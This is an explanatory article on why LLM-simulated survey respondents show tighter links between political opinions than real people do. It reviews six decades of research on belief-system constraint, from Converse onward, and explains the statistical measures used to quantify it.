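# Excess ideological consistency in simulated people compared with real belief systems

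## What does it mean for a simulated person to be too consistent?

A simulated respondent is a large language model, a text-predicting program like the one behind ChatGPT, that answers survey questions as a particular described person. Market researchers and social scientists use simulated respondents to test questionnaires before fielding them, to guess how hard-to-recruit people would react, and increasingly to replace human respondents. On some questions the simulated totals come close to the real ones, but the relationships between opinions are less accurate. For example, views on climate policy predict views on veterans' health care much better among simulated Americans than among real ones. Excess consistency is this tendency for simulated people's opinions to be more closely related than those of the people they represent.

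### From a persona to a public

A simulated person starts as a persona, a description that the model receives before any question. It can be a line of demographics or a page of life story. One persona in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) begins by describing a white man in his thirties who went to college and thinks of himself as a strong Democrat and a liberal. The researcher follows the persona with an instruction to answer as this person would, a survey question with numbered options, and a request for a single number. The model assigns a probability to each option, perhaps 60% to "support" and 25% to "strongly support", and the researcher draws one answer at random in those proportions. (If a commercial model's probabilities aren't available, the researcher uses the number it writes.) Asking several hundred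 personas every question produces a simulated public, whose answers an analyst can tabulate like any other poll.

The personas usually come from real surveys. For *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues took thousands of participants in large American surveys, wrote a short first-person backstory from each one's demographic answers, and had the model GPT-3 respond as that "silicon subject". Basing the backstories on a representative survey corrects for the model having learned from internet text, whose writers aren't a fair sample of voters. The researchers aimed to reproduce the spread of answers in a group, and said that this did not imply simulating any specific individual.

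Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared their answers with the participants' on 15 attitude questions. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the simulated answers correlated 0.59 with the estimated typical answer for someone of that profile, but only 0.28 with the answer of the person who supplied the profile. The correlations for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini were similar (0.55 and 0.26). Many people can fit the same persona and still disagree with each other, and the model's answer falls near the middle of theirs.

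In most published work, researchers put each question to the model separately, with no record of the earlier answers, as Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) point out in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. The simulated man's answer on taxes then can't influence his answer on guns, so any connection between the two must come through the persona, which is all they share. Other designs let earlier answers influence later ones. Kumagae and Kaneko included up to three of the respondent's earlier answers in each prompt, and Bang and colleagues had one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, answer a persona's whole questionnaire in one go.

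### Three things people call consistency

The everyday word covers several properties that can come apart, and only one of them is in excess here.

Consistency can mean freedom from contradiction. In an example from the political scientist Philip Converse, someone wants the government to spend more, collect less revenue and improve its budget balance, which is arithmetically impossible. Most political opinions don't contradict each other like this. A person can favour legal abortion, oppose higher taxes and support stricter gun laws, or hold any of the other seven combinations of views on those issues, without contradiction.

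One kind of consistency is what Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, called constraint, which is how well an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes can predict the others. Constraint does not require those attitudes to fit together logically. If everyone who wanted more spending also wanted lower taxes and a better budget balance, constraint would be perfect even though the three goals conflict.

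Constraint measured this way is a property of a population. A single simulated Democrat who takes the Democratic side on every issue isn't too consistent, because plenty of real Democrats do the same. A problem arises when nearly all simulated Democrats do. Calling a simulated person "too consistent" is therefore shorthand for saying that the simulated public has too few people who side with different parties on different issues.

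When people give the same answer to a question asked twice, survey researchers call it test-retest reliability. Bang and colleagues examined a panel of Americans who answered the same policy questions ten days apart, and found that 8.1% of the answers had crossed to the other side of the scale's midpoint. Reliability differs from constraint, which is how closely a population's answers on different issues are connected. Someone who consistently opposes abortion but wants higher taxes and tighter gun laws is reliable but adds nothing to constraint. Someone who ticks boxes at random scores low on both. After Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated totals to match human ones, personas run on the open model Qwen reached only 62% of human reliability, while personas run on Google's Gemma reached 109%. Both sets of answers were more tightly connected across issues than people's answers are, so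 simulated people can be too consistent across issues even when they change their answers too often.

Some papers use "consistency" in a different sense. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) defines it as giving similar answers across rewordings of a question, related questions on one topic, different answer formats, and translations. This mostly tests whether a model has stable values to report, much as test-retest reliability does. A model could pass easily and still simulate a population in which views on abortion predict views on taxes far more strongly than they do among real people.

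### Six people, three issues

Six invented Americans, three Democrats and three Republicans, are asked whether to keep abortion legal, raise taxes, and tighten gun laws. In the tight version of this public, every Democrat supports all three proposals and every Republican opposes all three. In the loose version, each person disagrees with their party on exactly one proposal.

| Person (party) | Tight: abortion | Tight: taxes | Tight: guns | Loose: abortion | Loose: taxes | Loose: guns |
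|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (D) | yes | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| Omar (D) | yes | yes | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| Dana (D) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
| Frank (R) | no | no | no | **yes** | no | no |
| Lena (R) | no | no | no | no | **yes** | no |
| Carl (R) | no | no | no | no | no | **yes** |
| Total in favour | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

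The bottom row is what a newspaper would print, and it is the same for both publics, but the tight public contains two kinds of person and the loose one contains six. In the tight public, a person's position on abortion always predicts their position on taxes. In the loose public, guessing that a person takes the same side on both is right for Dana and Carl and wrong for the other four. (The opposite guess would do a little better than chance, but only because the example has so few people, who each stray exactly once.) Party still correctly predicts four of the six people's positions on any proposal in the loose public.

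Breaking the totals down by party would distinguish these two publics, since all three Democrats back each proposal in the tight public and only two of three do in the loose one. But two publics can have the same party breakdown even when their beliefs are connected very differently. Suppose Ruth rejects the Democratic position on all three proposals, Frank rejects the Republican position on all three, and everyone else sticks with their party. Two of three Democrats and one of three Republicans now back each proposal, so both the totals and the party breakdown match the loose public. Yet each person again answers all yes or all no, as in the tight public, so their answer on abortion perfectly predicts their answer on taxes.

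### Matching totals in real surveys

The simplest way to match the human totals on every question uses no language model. It draws each simulated person's answer to each question at random in the human proportions, ignoring their other answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), an audit of simulated respondents, includes this procedure as a baseline and describes it as the strongest baseline on the distribution of answers alone and the weakest on correlation. The simulated people it produces have no belief system, which comparing totals would not reveal.

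Kumagae and Kaneko compared the same random procedure with six language models, using 100 questions from each of two surveys of US residents. They treated each respondent's full list of answers as a point and measured how far real people lie from the nearest generated one, on a scale where 1 is about what a second sample of real people would score. On the first survey, the random procedure scored 1.16, and the language models did worse, scoring between 1.20 and 1.28, even though they had personas to work from. This shows that a simulated public can fail to match a real one in a way that no question-by-question check would catch. It doesn't by itself show that the models' people are too consistent, because the measure registers any mismatch between real and generated people.

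A model that matches human totals more closely can match the correlations between opinions slightly less well. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared a model given persona prompts with one further trained on text by members of particular demographic groups. The further-trained model came closer to the human totals on the World Values Survey. The persona-prompted model came marginally closer to the human correlations, but neither model matched them well. Williams and colleagues computed these correlations across the average answers of ten demographic groups, so their result concerns how opinions line up between groups and is only indirect evidence about individuals.

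Bang and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the six-person example. They gave personas demographics, a party and an ideology, then adjusted the personas' answers so that the totals for each question matched those of a human sample. Opinions in different policy areas were still 1.54 times as correlated as in the real public with Qwen, and 2.43 times with Gemma. Matching the totals within each party as well lowered these ratios to 1.21 and 2.03, which removed much of Qwen's excess on this measure but rather little of Gemma's. For comparison, two random halves of the human sample differed by a factor of about 1.06.

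Drawing answers at random makes simulated people not consistent enough, and using personas makes them too consistent, but both methods can pass a test that checks only the totals for each answer. Some simulators therefore use separate components to estimate how often each answer occurs and which answers occur together, as in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026).

### Why it matters outside polling

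Pollsters could tolerate some excess consistency, since a forecast of support for a tax rise needs only the total. More demanding uses have been proposed or tested, and in these the particular combination of views matters because it is a large part of what makes a simulated person stand for someone in particular. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained models to speak for absent members of small British groups seeking a consensus statement. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, gave models written biographies of imaginary voters and had them either predict each person's vote or judge which vote would serve that person's interests over the coming decades. They relate this choice to the idea of acting on the values people would hold with better information and more time to think.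 The book chapter *Simulating Values* proposes forecasting what a representative set of personas would value after reflection, then using the forecast as a target for AI systems. In a LessWrong thread about a similar idea, *Alignment do what I would have wanted you to do*, one commenter objected that a model told to do what someone would have wanted will instead produce the text that usually follows such a request.

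### Two open questions

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, on 52 attitude questions and found substantially higher constraint in the simulated answers. Bang and colleagues found that, before any adjustment of totals, correlations between unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times the human level. But part of this gap could come from noise in the human answers. When respondents misread a question or pick an option just to finish the interview, the measured connection between opinions weakens, even though the opinions themselves are no less connected. How much of the gap this noise explains has to be measured.

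Excess consistency may also spoil the starting point for reflection. Accounts of what a person would value on reflection usually begin with the views the person actually has, including the awkward ones, and adjust them until judgments and principles fit. If a simulated Ruth already agrees with her party about abortion, the model has replaced that adjustment with a guess about which views go together. Perhaps little is lost if the real Ruth would have come round to the party's view after thinking it over. But if she would have kept her view on abortion and changed her mind about taxes instead, the simulation started from a view she neither held nor would have reached.

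## How loosely connected are real people's political beliefs?

Whether simulated people are too consistent depends on how consistent real people are, and political scientists have disagreed about that for sixty years. The disagreement began with Converse's 1964 essay, which drew on interviews with national samples of Americans between 1956 and 1960. Converse concluded that most people's opinions on national issues were only weakly related, and that many survey answers didn't express an opinion. Later researchers have mostly accepted his data but disagreed about how to interpret them.

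### What goes with what

Most research on constraint studies static constraint, or how well one view predicts another at a single moment. Converse also defined dynamic constraint, which is whether a change in one view leads to changes in others. Suppose a woman supports both a policy and a party, and the party then turns against the policy. If the two belong to one belief system in her mind, she either supports the party less or changes her mind about the policy. If she goes on supporting both without noticing a problem, dynamic constraint is absent. A single survey can measure static constraint, but to measure dynamic constraint, researchers have to follow people whose views are changing or change one of the views themselves.

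Converse thought logic explained little of either kind. Americans who favoured more government welfare services tended to be the ones who most insisted on cutting taxes. Packages of ideas that feel natural to insiders can look odd to everyone else. Visitors to the Shakers, a celibate and plainly dressed religious sect, expected them to shun machinery as the Amish do, but found they had invented a forerunner of the washing machine. Packages also change over time. By the 1960s the temperance movement seemed to belong with the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

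Converse thought that constraint was mainly social. In his view, a tiny number of people combine ideas into a system, and everyone else receives them as a bundle. People need to learn only which ideas go together, which is much easier than learning why. Most Americans of the time had probably picked up the idea that Communists are atheists, but Converse doubted that more than a quarter would try to explain the connection. Since both kinds of knowledge spread unevenly, he expected constraint to be weakest among people who paid the least attention to politics.

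### Voters and candidates

In 1956 interviewers asked a national sample to talk about the parties and candidates in their own words. Converse sorted the replies into five levels by how broad a grasp of politics each seemed to show.

| Level | How people judged parties and candidates | Share of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Ideologue | By an abstract yardstick, almost always liberal versus conservative | 2.5% |
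| Near-ideologue | Mentioned such a yardstick but relied on it little, or seemed unsure what it meant | 9% |
| Group interest | By which groups, such as farmers or working people, they would help or hurt | 42% |
| Nature of the times | By whether they had presided over war or peace, boom or slump, or by one narrow policy | 24% |
| No issue content | By personality or bare party loyalty, or had nothing to offer | 22.5% |

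One man at the group-interest level called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for working men and he was one. Asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, he felt strongly that it should. His other answers were also unrelated to socialist doctrine. The few ideas in his belief system were tightly connected, but public ownership wasn't among them. Converse didn't regard him as confused about his own interests.

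People who can't describe their principles may still follow them. To test this, Converse compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a sample of the public in the same year, using similar questions on seven issues. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of answers, where 0 means one answer doesn't help predict the other and 1 means it predicts the other perfectly.

| Pair of answers | Candidates | Public |
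|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | .53 | .23 |
| Two foreign issues | .37 | .23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | .25 | .11 |
| An issue and party preference | .39 | .11 |

These averages somewhat overstate how connected the public's opinions were. Converse averaged the sizes of the correlations and ignored their signs, so a pair of opinions counted as connected even when the public combined them in the opposite way from the candidates. For example, candidates who favoured federal aid to schools tended to favour an active role for America abroad (.35), while members of the public who favoured school aid leaned slightly towards isolationism (−.17). With the signs kept, the public's average correlation between a domestic and a foreign issue drops from .11 to about .02. Even within domestic policy, some opinions that were strongly linked among candidates were nearly unrelated among the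 public. Views on government job guarantees and on government's role in housing and power correlated at .59 among candidates and .08 among the public.

Questions about race were an exception. The public's answers on school desegregation and on fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing had a correlation of .57, higher than any pair of answers used in the table. Among candidates, a roughly comparable pair had a correlation of only .31. Converse thought many voters understood both questions as asking how they felt towards Black people, while candidates also had views on what the federal government should be allowed to do. A population's measured level of constraint therefore depends on which questions the survey includes.

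### The same question two years later

Converse's most disputed evidence came from asking the same people the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse did not interview members of Congress repeatedly, but he estimated from voting records that 18 in 20 would have kept their positions. Voters' party loyalties were far more stable than their views on any issue.

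Converse found that answers from 1956 predicted answers in 1960 as well as answers from 1958 did. If people had genuinely been changing their minds, the changes would have accumulated and the older answers would have predicted less well. He proposed instead that each issue divides the public into people with a perfectly stable opinion and people who answer at random. On an evenly split question, if 6 people in 20 never change their answer and the other 14 answer at random, about 7 of the 14 will repeat their earlier answer by chance, which gives the 13 in 20 he observed. This model fitted the answers on private enterprise in housing and power almost perfectly, and Converse estimated that under 20% of the electorate had real opinions on that issue. The model fitted other issues less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds.

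Political scientists call the random answers non-attitudes, meaning survey answers with no settled opinion behind them. Converse also used these answers to argue against a kinder interpretation of the low correlations, in which people who follow politics less closely do have organised beliefs, but each person organises them differently, so no pattern shows up in the population. If that were true, each person's answers should at least be stable over time, but on a typical issue they were only somewhat more stable than coin flips. This argument works only if the instability came from people's opinions and not from the survey questions.

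### Vague questions or mixed feelings?

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed nearly all of the inconsistency in Converse's case to vagueness in the questions, using a model that allowed for it. Someone with a fixed opinion may still waver over whether a vaguely worded statement matches it, or whether "agree" or "strongly agree" comes closer. Converse's evidence against gradual change also fits this account. If opinions stay fixed and each interview adds new random error, answers four years apart will resemble each other as much as answers two years apart.

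Converse had anticipated the objection. He found that people who had shown unprompted concern about an issue elsewhere in their interviews gave substantially more stable answers to the standard question about it than other people did. The stability of their answers began to approach that of party loyalties. Everyone heard the same wording, so the wording can't fully explain the unstable answers. But a vague question may be vague mainly to people who haven't thought about the subject, in which case the unreliability depends on both the question and the person.

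Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged each person's answers to several questions on the same broad subject, such as government's role in the economy, so that random errors would partly cancel out. The averages were much more stable than single answers, and with enough questions they approached the stability of party identification. Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, used the same method and found that the connections between broad policy areas grew stronger as they averaged more questions.

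But averaging removes real detail along with the noise. A man who wants much more spending on health and much less on welfare gets the same middling score as a man with no strong view on either. Two averages can therefore correlate well even when many people hold unusual views on particular policies. The results refute the idea that most voters have no political leanings, but they don't establish that a voter's view on gun control follows from their view on health insurance.

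Zaller and Feldman (1992) questioned the assumption that each person has one true opinion for a survey to uncover. They argued that people hold conflicting considerations about most issues and answer based on whichever come to mind, a theory Zaller developed in a book the same year. Someone asked about cutting public spending might think of a wasteful local project in March and a parent's medical bills in May, and sincerely give opposite answers. Freeder and Turney treat this theory as an extension of Converse's work and contrast it with the measurement-error explanation. But the theory is more generous to voters than Converse was, since it treats unstable answers as a sign of ambivalence rather than of having nothing in mind.

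Recent experiments complicate all these accounts. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice within a few minutes, with similar questions in between to hide the repetition. Most of the questions asked people to choose between two candidates described by lists of characteristics. Across 53 surveys, 23% of people switched their answer, compared with the 50% that random answers would produce. Nothing relevant could have changed in so short a time. Rewriting four questions from a major election survey to meet current standards did not clearly change how often people switched.

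Jenke and King also tested whether people change their answers because different considerations come to mind each time. If so, putting the same question just before the survey item both times should make their answers more stable. It had almost no effect. This counts somewhat against Zaller and Feldman's explanation but doesn't refute it, because one preceding question can't control everything that comes to mind.

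Jenke and King's own explanation is that people choose partly at random, even when they know what they prefer. They told participants that one candidate had a three in four chance of being the better choice, gave no other information, and asked for votes in four separate contests. The best strategy was to choose that candidate every time, yet 45% of participants did not. Across eight such experiments, an average of about half did not. If someone picks an option with probability *p* each time, the chance of giving two different answers is 2*p*(1 − *p*). A person with a clear preference, who chooses the same candidate 87% of the time, will therefore switch about 23% of the time.

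The rate of switching depends on the task. Far fewer answers changed sides in Bang and colleagues' ten-day panel, so the 23% figure shouldn't be applied to every political opinion. But whatever its source, random variation makes opinions look less connected than they are. Researchers disagree about what a perfect survey would find. In Achen's account it would find a fixed opinion, in Zaller and Feldman's a balance of competing thoughts, and in Converse's no opinion for many respondents.

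### Sorted parties, unsorted opinions

By the 2000s American politicians had moved far apart, and many commentators assumed that voters had too. Baldassarri and Gelman checked this using survey data on 47 issues from the American National Election Studies, covering 1972 to 2004. They tracked how closely people's opinions matched their party and, separately, how closely their opinions on different issues matched one another.

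| Average correlation | Level | Rise per decade |
|---|---|---|
| An issue and party identification | .17 | .05 |
| An issue and liberal–conservative identification | .22 | .04 |
| Two issues | .15 | .02 |

An average correlation of .15 is weak. If two yes-or-no questions correlated at .15 and each split the public evenly, someone who knew a person's answer to one would guess the other correctly about 57 or 58 times in 100. About two-thirds of issue pairs had correlations between .04 and .26. Pairs of economic issues and pairs of civil rights issues each averaged .25, while pairs from different policy areas averaged about .11.

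Party labels can become better predictors of policy opinions without anyone changing those opinions. For example, a conservative Southerner who votes Democratic out of family habit might switch parties as the national parties separate and he notices that his views are closer to the Republicans'. His switch strengthens the correlation between party and opinion but leaves the correlation between opinions on taxes and opinions on abortion unchanged. Baldassarri and Gelman concluded that this kind of re-sorting accounted for most of the change they observed. The pattern was clearest for moral issues such as abortion and gay rights. Their correlation with party grew by about .08 per decade, while their correlation with other issues grew no faster than the general rate of .02.

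Few partisans held the full set of party views even in 2004. Baldassarri and Gelman found that only 15% of Republicans called themselves conservative and also took the conservative side on abortion, affirmative action and health insurance. Little more than 10% of Democrats called themselves liberal and took the liberal side on all three issues. These figures somewhat exaggerate dissent, because Baldassarri and Gelman counted people who didn't place themselves on the liberal–conservative scale as dissenters. Still, a simulator that gave every Republican all four conservative answers would have accurately described only a small minority of them.

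### Has the public become more consistent since?

Several researchers think Americans' political opinions have become more closely connected. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*, the sociologist Austin Kozlowski described his work with James Murphy. They found that Americans were quickly bringing their opinions into line with their party, and that their opinions on different issues were now increasingly in line with each other too. Baldassarri and Gelman had looked for both trends but found little of the second.

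Long comparisons are difficult partly because an issue can acquire a political meaning it used to lack, as the environment did. *Constrained Citizens* (Hare, 2022) allows for this by using a statistical model in which each issue's relationship to a general left–right dimension can change over time. Between 1980 and 2016, attitudes on a range of long-standing disputes came to fit a single dimension better.

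Wattenberg (2019), in *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems*, reused Converse's method of coding what people say about the parties in their own words. Americans now mention many more policies, and far fewer of them just credit a party with good times or blame it for bad ones. Wattenberg concluded that the share of the electorate constrained by ideology had risen dramatically since the early 1960s. Abramowitz combined opinions into a single liberal–conservative scale and found Democrats overwhelmingly on the left, Republicans overwhelmingly on the right, and little overlap. But a combined scale, like any average, can hide dissent on individual issues. A Republican who disagrees with the party on guns and health care can still sit well to the right overall.

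This is good evidence that constraint has grown, and the 2004 figures probably understate it today. But it doesn't show that most people have become predictable. Even if the average correlation between two issues had doubled to .30, using a person's answer on one evenly split issue to guess their answer on another would give the right answer only 65% of the time.

More constraint doesn't necessarily mean more understanding, either. Groenendyk (2022) argues that people adopt their ideological group's positions partly because they want to conform to its norms. Coppock and Green (2022) looked for dynamic constraint among political elites, whose opinions Converse had found so well organised, and didn't find it. The elites' opinions matched at any given moment, but a change in one didn't carry over to the others as it should in a working system of ideas. An experiment by Coppock and Green points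 to a social explanation, that elites may be more likely than ordinary people to be criticised for taking inconsistent positions.

### People with their own reasons

If politicians' packages of positions owe so much to history and social pressure, a voter who departs from them hasn't necessarily made a mistake. A devout Catholic might oppose both abortion and the death penalty and want a generous welfare state. A rancher might distrust gun laws and depend on public health insurance. Each combination makes sense given the person's life, and each lowers the correlations between positions in a survey of Americans. Baldassarri and Gelman give a toy example in which half of a population prefers green to yellow and half prefers circles to triangles. If the two preferences are unrelated, knowing which colour a person prefers doesn't help predict which shape they prefer, and nobody would think the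 population was confused because of that.

Evidence from other countries supports this. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2019), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, examined surveys from 99 nations. The American pattern, in which cultural conservatives also tend to favour free markets, was uncommon. More often, people who wanted to protect traditional culture also tended to want the government to protect them economically. This combination of views looks inconsistent in the United States but is ordinary in much of the world.

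Converse's objection to idiosyncratic belief systems still applies to some people. Someone who opposes a policy this year and supports it two years later, without knowing why, isn't following a private philosophy. Baldassarri and Gelman also attribute part of the low constraint they found to lack of interest in politics. But if much of the instability comes from vague questions or from chance in answering, as Achen, and Jenke and King, argue in different ways, then Converse's evidence can't rule out that most of the public holds reasoned but unusual combinations of views. A correlation alone can't distinguish people who hold such combinations from people with no opinion. Asking the same person again, or asking for their reasons, is more informative.

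Researchers on all sides agree that people's specific opinions are modestly connected on average, and more strongly connected among people engaged in politics. In Baldassarri and Gelman's data, constraint was higher among activists, people with a strong interest in politics and people who had been to college. Converse suspected that commentators overlook less engaged people because they mostly meet engaged ones. By his estimate, the most politically sophisticated 6% of the electorate made up more than 15% of the audience at a typical political rally, while the least sophisticated 21% made up about 1%.

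## How is the tightness of a belief system measured?

Most measures of constraint in this literature start from the correlation between people's answers to two questions. A survey with dozens of questions produces hundreds of correlations, and researchers have several ways to condense them into a single number. The resulting numbers usually, but not always, rise and fall together, and random answering distorts all of them.

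### Correlations between answers

To compute the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, an analyst notes how far each person's answer lies from the average on each question, multiplies the two distances, adds up the products, and rescales the total to lie between −1 and 1:

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²]

In the loose public of six people described earlier, the average answer to each proposal is ½ if yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Two people give the same answer on abortion as on taxes, and four give different answers. Each match adds ¼ to the numerator and each mismatch subtracts ¼, so the numerator is −½. The denominator is 1½, which makes the correlation −0.33. In the tight public, all six give matching answers, and the correlation is 1.

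A correlation matrix is a grid showing the correlation between each pair of questions, with 1s on the diagonal because each question correlates perfectly with itself. Four questions make six pairs, and the 52 questions that Barrie and Cerina used make 1,326.

Survey answers come in a few ordered steps, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", and this coarseness usually lowers Pearson correlations. Barrie and Cerina used polychoric correlations, which are designed to undo the effect. The method treats each answer as a slice of a continuous opinion: people whose support passes one threshold tick "agree", and people whose support passes a higher one tick "strongly agree". It assumes that the underlying opinions follow a two-dimensional bell curve φ with correlation *ρ*. The probability of giving answer *i* to one question and *j* to the other is then

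P(*i*, *j*) = ∬ φ(*u*, *v*; *ρ*) d*u* d*v*

where the integral covers the region between the thresholds for those two answers. The analyst chooses the thresholds and the *ρ* that best fit the observed table of answers. For two evenly split yes-or-no questions this simplifies to *ρ* = sin(π*r*/2). If two-thirds of people give matching answers, the Pearson correlation is 0.33 and the polychoric correlation is 0.50.

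Constraint figures from papers that use different correlations therefore aren't directly comparable. Comparisons within a paper are safer. Bang and colleagues used Pearson correlations, and their ranking of simulation methods barely changed when they switched to polychoric ones.

### Condensing the matrix

The simplest summary is the mean absolute correlation between issue domains. Bang and colleagues take every pair of questions from different policy areas, ignore the signs, and average:

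mean |*r*| = Σ|*r*| / number of cross-domain pairs

With two questions on taxes and two on policing, there are four pairs that cross domains. If their correlations are 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and 0, the mean absolute correlation is 0.1. Leaving out pairs within a domain makes sense because two questions about climate policy partly measure the same thing. One drawback of ignoring signs is that chance correlations don't cancel out. Among 155 respondents, two unrelated questions will typically show a correlation of about 0.06 in one direction or the other, so a fair comparison needs human and simulated samples of the same size.

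The other summaries use the matrix's eigenvalues. An analyst can replace *k* correlated questions with *k* uncorrelated scales, each a weighted combination of the answers. The first scale, called the first principal component, captures as much of the variation between people as a single scale can. The second captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. Each scale's eigenvalue, λ, is the amount of variation it captures. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix always add up to *k* (Del Giudice, 2020, *Effective Dimensionality*).

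When *k* questions all have the same correlation *r* with each other, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (*k* − 1)*r* and all the others are 1 − *r*. Four questions with correlations of 0.1 have eigenvalues of 1.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Raising the correlations to 0.5 changes these to 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5.

Three measures follow from these numbers:

- The first component's share of the variance is λ₁/*k*. A high share means that one scale, often something like left versus right, goes a long way towards describing everyone.
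- The participation ratio is (Σλ)²/Σλ². It gives the effective number of independent dimensions in the answers, from 1 up to *k*.
- Effective dependence is commonly written as 1 − det(*R*)^(1/*k*), where det(*R*), the determinant of the matrix, is the product of the eigenvalues. It runs from 0 to 1.

| Four questions, all correlations equal to | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component's share | 25% | 32.5% | 62.5% | 100% |
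| Participation ratio | 4 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Determinant | 1 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Effective dependence | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1 |

The determinant is the least intuitive of these measures. Tulane University's *The Inverted Correlation Matrix* relates it to the volume of the cloud formed by plotting each person's answers as a point. The cloud is a sphere when the answers are uncorrelated, and it flattens as they become correlated. *Descriptive measures of multivariate scatter and linear dependence* (Peña and Rodríguez, 2003) proposed effective dependence for comparing groups with different numbers of variables. Some versions use the exponent 1/(*k* − 1), which would change the example's 0.01 and 0.25 to 0.02 and 0.32.

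The participation ratio also equals *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*q*), where *q* is the average squared correlation. Squaring makes weak correlations tiny, so the ratio hardly responds to them. Doubling them from 0.1 to 0.2 only lowers it from 3.9 to 3.6. Very different patterns in the data can produce the same ratio, so Del Giudice warns against using it to infer the data's shape. A ratio of 2.3, for example, doesn't mean that the public has two or three ideologies.

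Suppose four questions form two pairs, with a perfect correlation within each pair and none between pairs. The eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0. The first component's share is 50% and the participation ratio is 2, both close to their values when every correlation is 0.5. But effective dependence is 1, its maximum, because one zero eigenvalue makes the product of the eigenvalues zero. If each pair is a policy domain, the mean correlation between domains is 0. So a survey with two nearly identical questions can have high effective dependence even when views on one subject don't predict views on another.

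All three eigenvalue measures also depend on the number of questions. If every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.1, the first component's share of the variance falls from 32.5% with four questions to about 12% with 52, while effective dependence rises from 0.01 to 0.07. So comparisons are informative only when they use the same questions.

Two publics can have the same overall constraint and still combine opinions differently. If every human correlation is 0.1 and every simulated one is −0.1, the mean absolute correlation is 0.1 for both. Williams and colleagues therefore compare the correlation matrices entry by entry and take the square root of the average squared difference, which is 0.2 in this example.

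### How much party explains

None of these measures refers to party. The share of answer variance explained by party compares the differences between party averages with the differences between individuals:

*R*² = variance of party averages / variance of all answers

In the loose public, two of the three Democrats and one of the three Republicans back each proposal. Each party's average is 1/6 away from the overall average of ½, so the variance of the party averages is 1/36. Dividing that by the variance of individual answers, 1/4, gives an *R*² of 1/9, or 11%. In the tight public, *R*² is 100%.

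In the version where Ruth and Frank reject their own party's whole package, party also explains 11% of the answers, even though every pair of proposals has a correlation of 1. Researchers therefore need to measure constraint and the influence of party separately, as Baldassarri and Gelman did.

When there are two parties and party is the only thing that two answers have in common, the correlation between the issues equals the product of their correlations with party. If each issue has a correlation of 0.5 with party, the two issues correlate at 0.25. For the Americans in Baldassarri and Gelman's data, the average issue correlated with party at 0.17, which would produce a correlation of only about 0.03 between issues. The actual average was 0.15, so most of the correlation between issues came from something other than party. An analyst can run the same check on simulated people by subtracting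 the answers that their personas predict and measuring the correlation that remains.

The whole persona can take the place of party in *R*², but simulated answers often vary less than human ones, which makes the percentages hard to compare. Suchecki and Florès therefore also report explained variance in human units:

explained variance = *R*² × (variance of simulated answers / variance of human answers)

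Suppose a persona's attributes explain 80% of the variance in simulated answers, and simulated answers have half the variance of human ones. The explained variance then equals 40% of the total human variance. If the same attributes explain 20% of the variance in real people's answers, they explain four times as much in the simulation when measured as a percentage of each group's own variance, but twice as much in absolute terms.

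### What random answers do to a correlation

Suppose people's opinions on two issues correlate at 0.4, but each answer also contains some random error. If the errors on one question are unrelated to everything else, they don't affect how the two opinions vary together. But they do make the answers more spread out, and a correlation is measured relative to that spread. When half the variance in each set of answers is error, the observed correlation is 0.2. The general formula is

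observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*)

Reliability here is the share of variance that isn't error, and researchers usually estimate it by asking the same people again. In the example it is 0.5 for both questions, so 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much noise in human answers lowers measured constraint. In the ten-day panel that Bang and colleagues used, repeated answers to the same question correlated at 0.65 to 0.75 on average, depending on how strongly people identified with a party. Error of that size would make a human public look about two-thirds to three-quarters as constrained as it is. A simulated public with the same underlying opinions and no random error would appear 1.3 to 1.5 times as constrained as the human one. The true effect is probably a little smaller, because some people really changed their minds during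 the ten days, which also lowers the correlation. If a simulated public is three times as constrained as the human one, random error in the human answers explains only part of the gap.

Low reliability also changes the other measures of constraint. If the four questions with true correlations of 0.5 have a reliability of 0.5, their observed correlations are 0.25. The participation ratio then rises from 2.3 to 3.4, and effective dependence falls from 0.25 to 0.07.

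Suchecki and Florès correct *R*² by dividing it by the reliability of the answers, which assumes the persona's attributes contain no error. An observed *R*² of 20% with a reliability of 0.5 becomes 40%.

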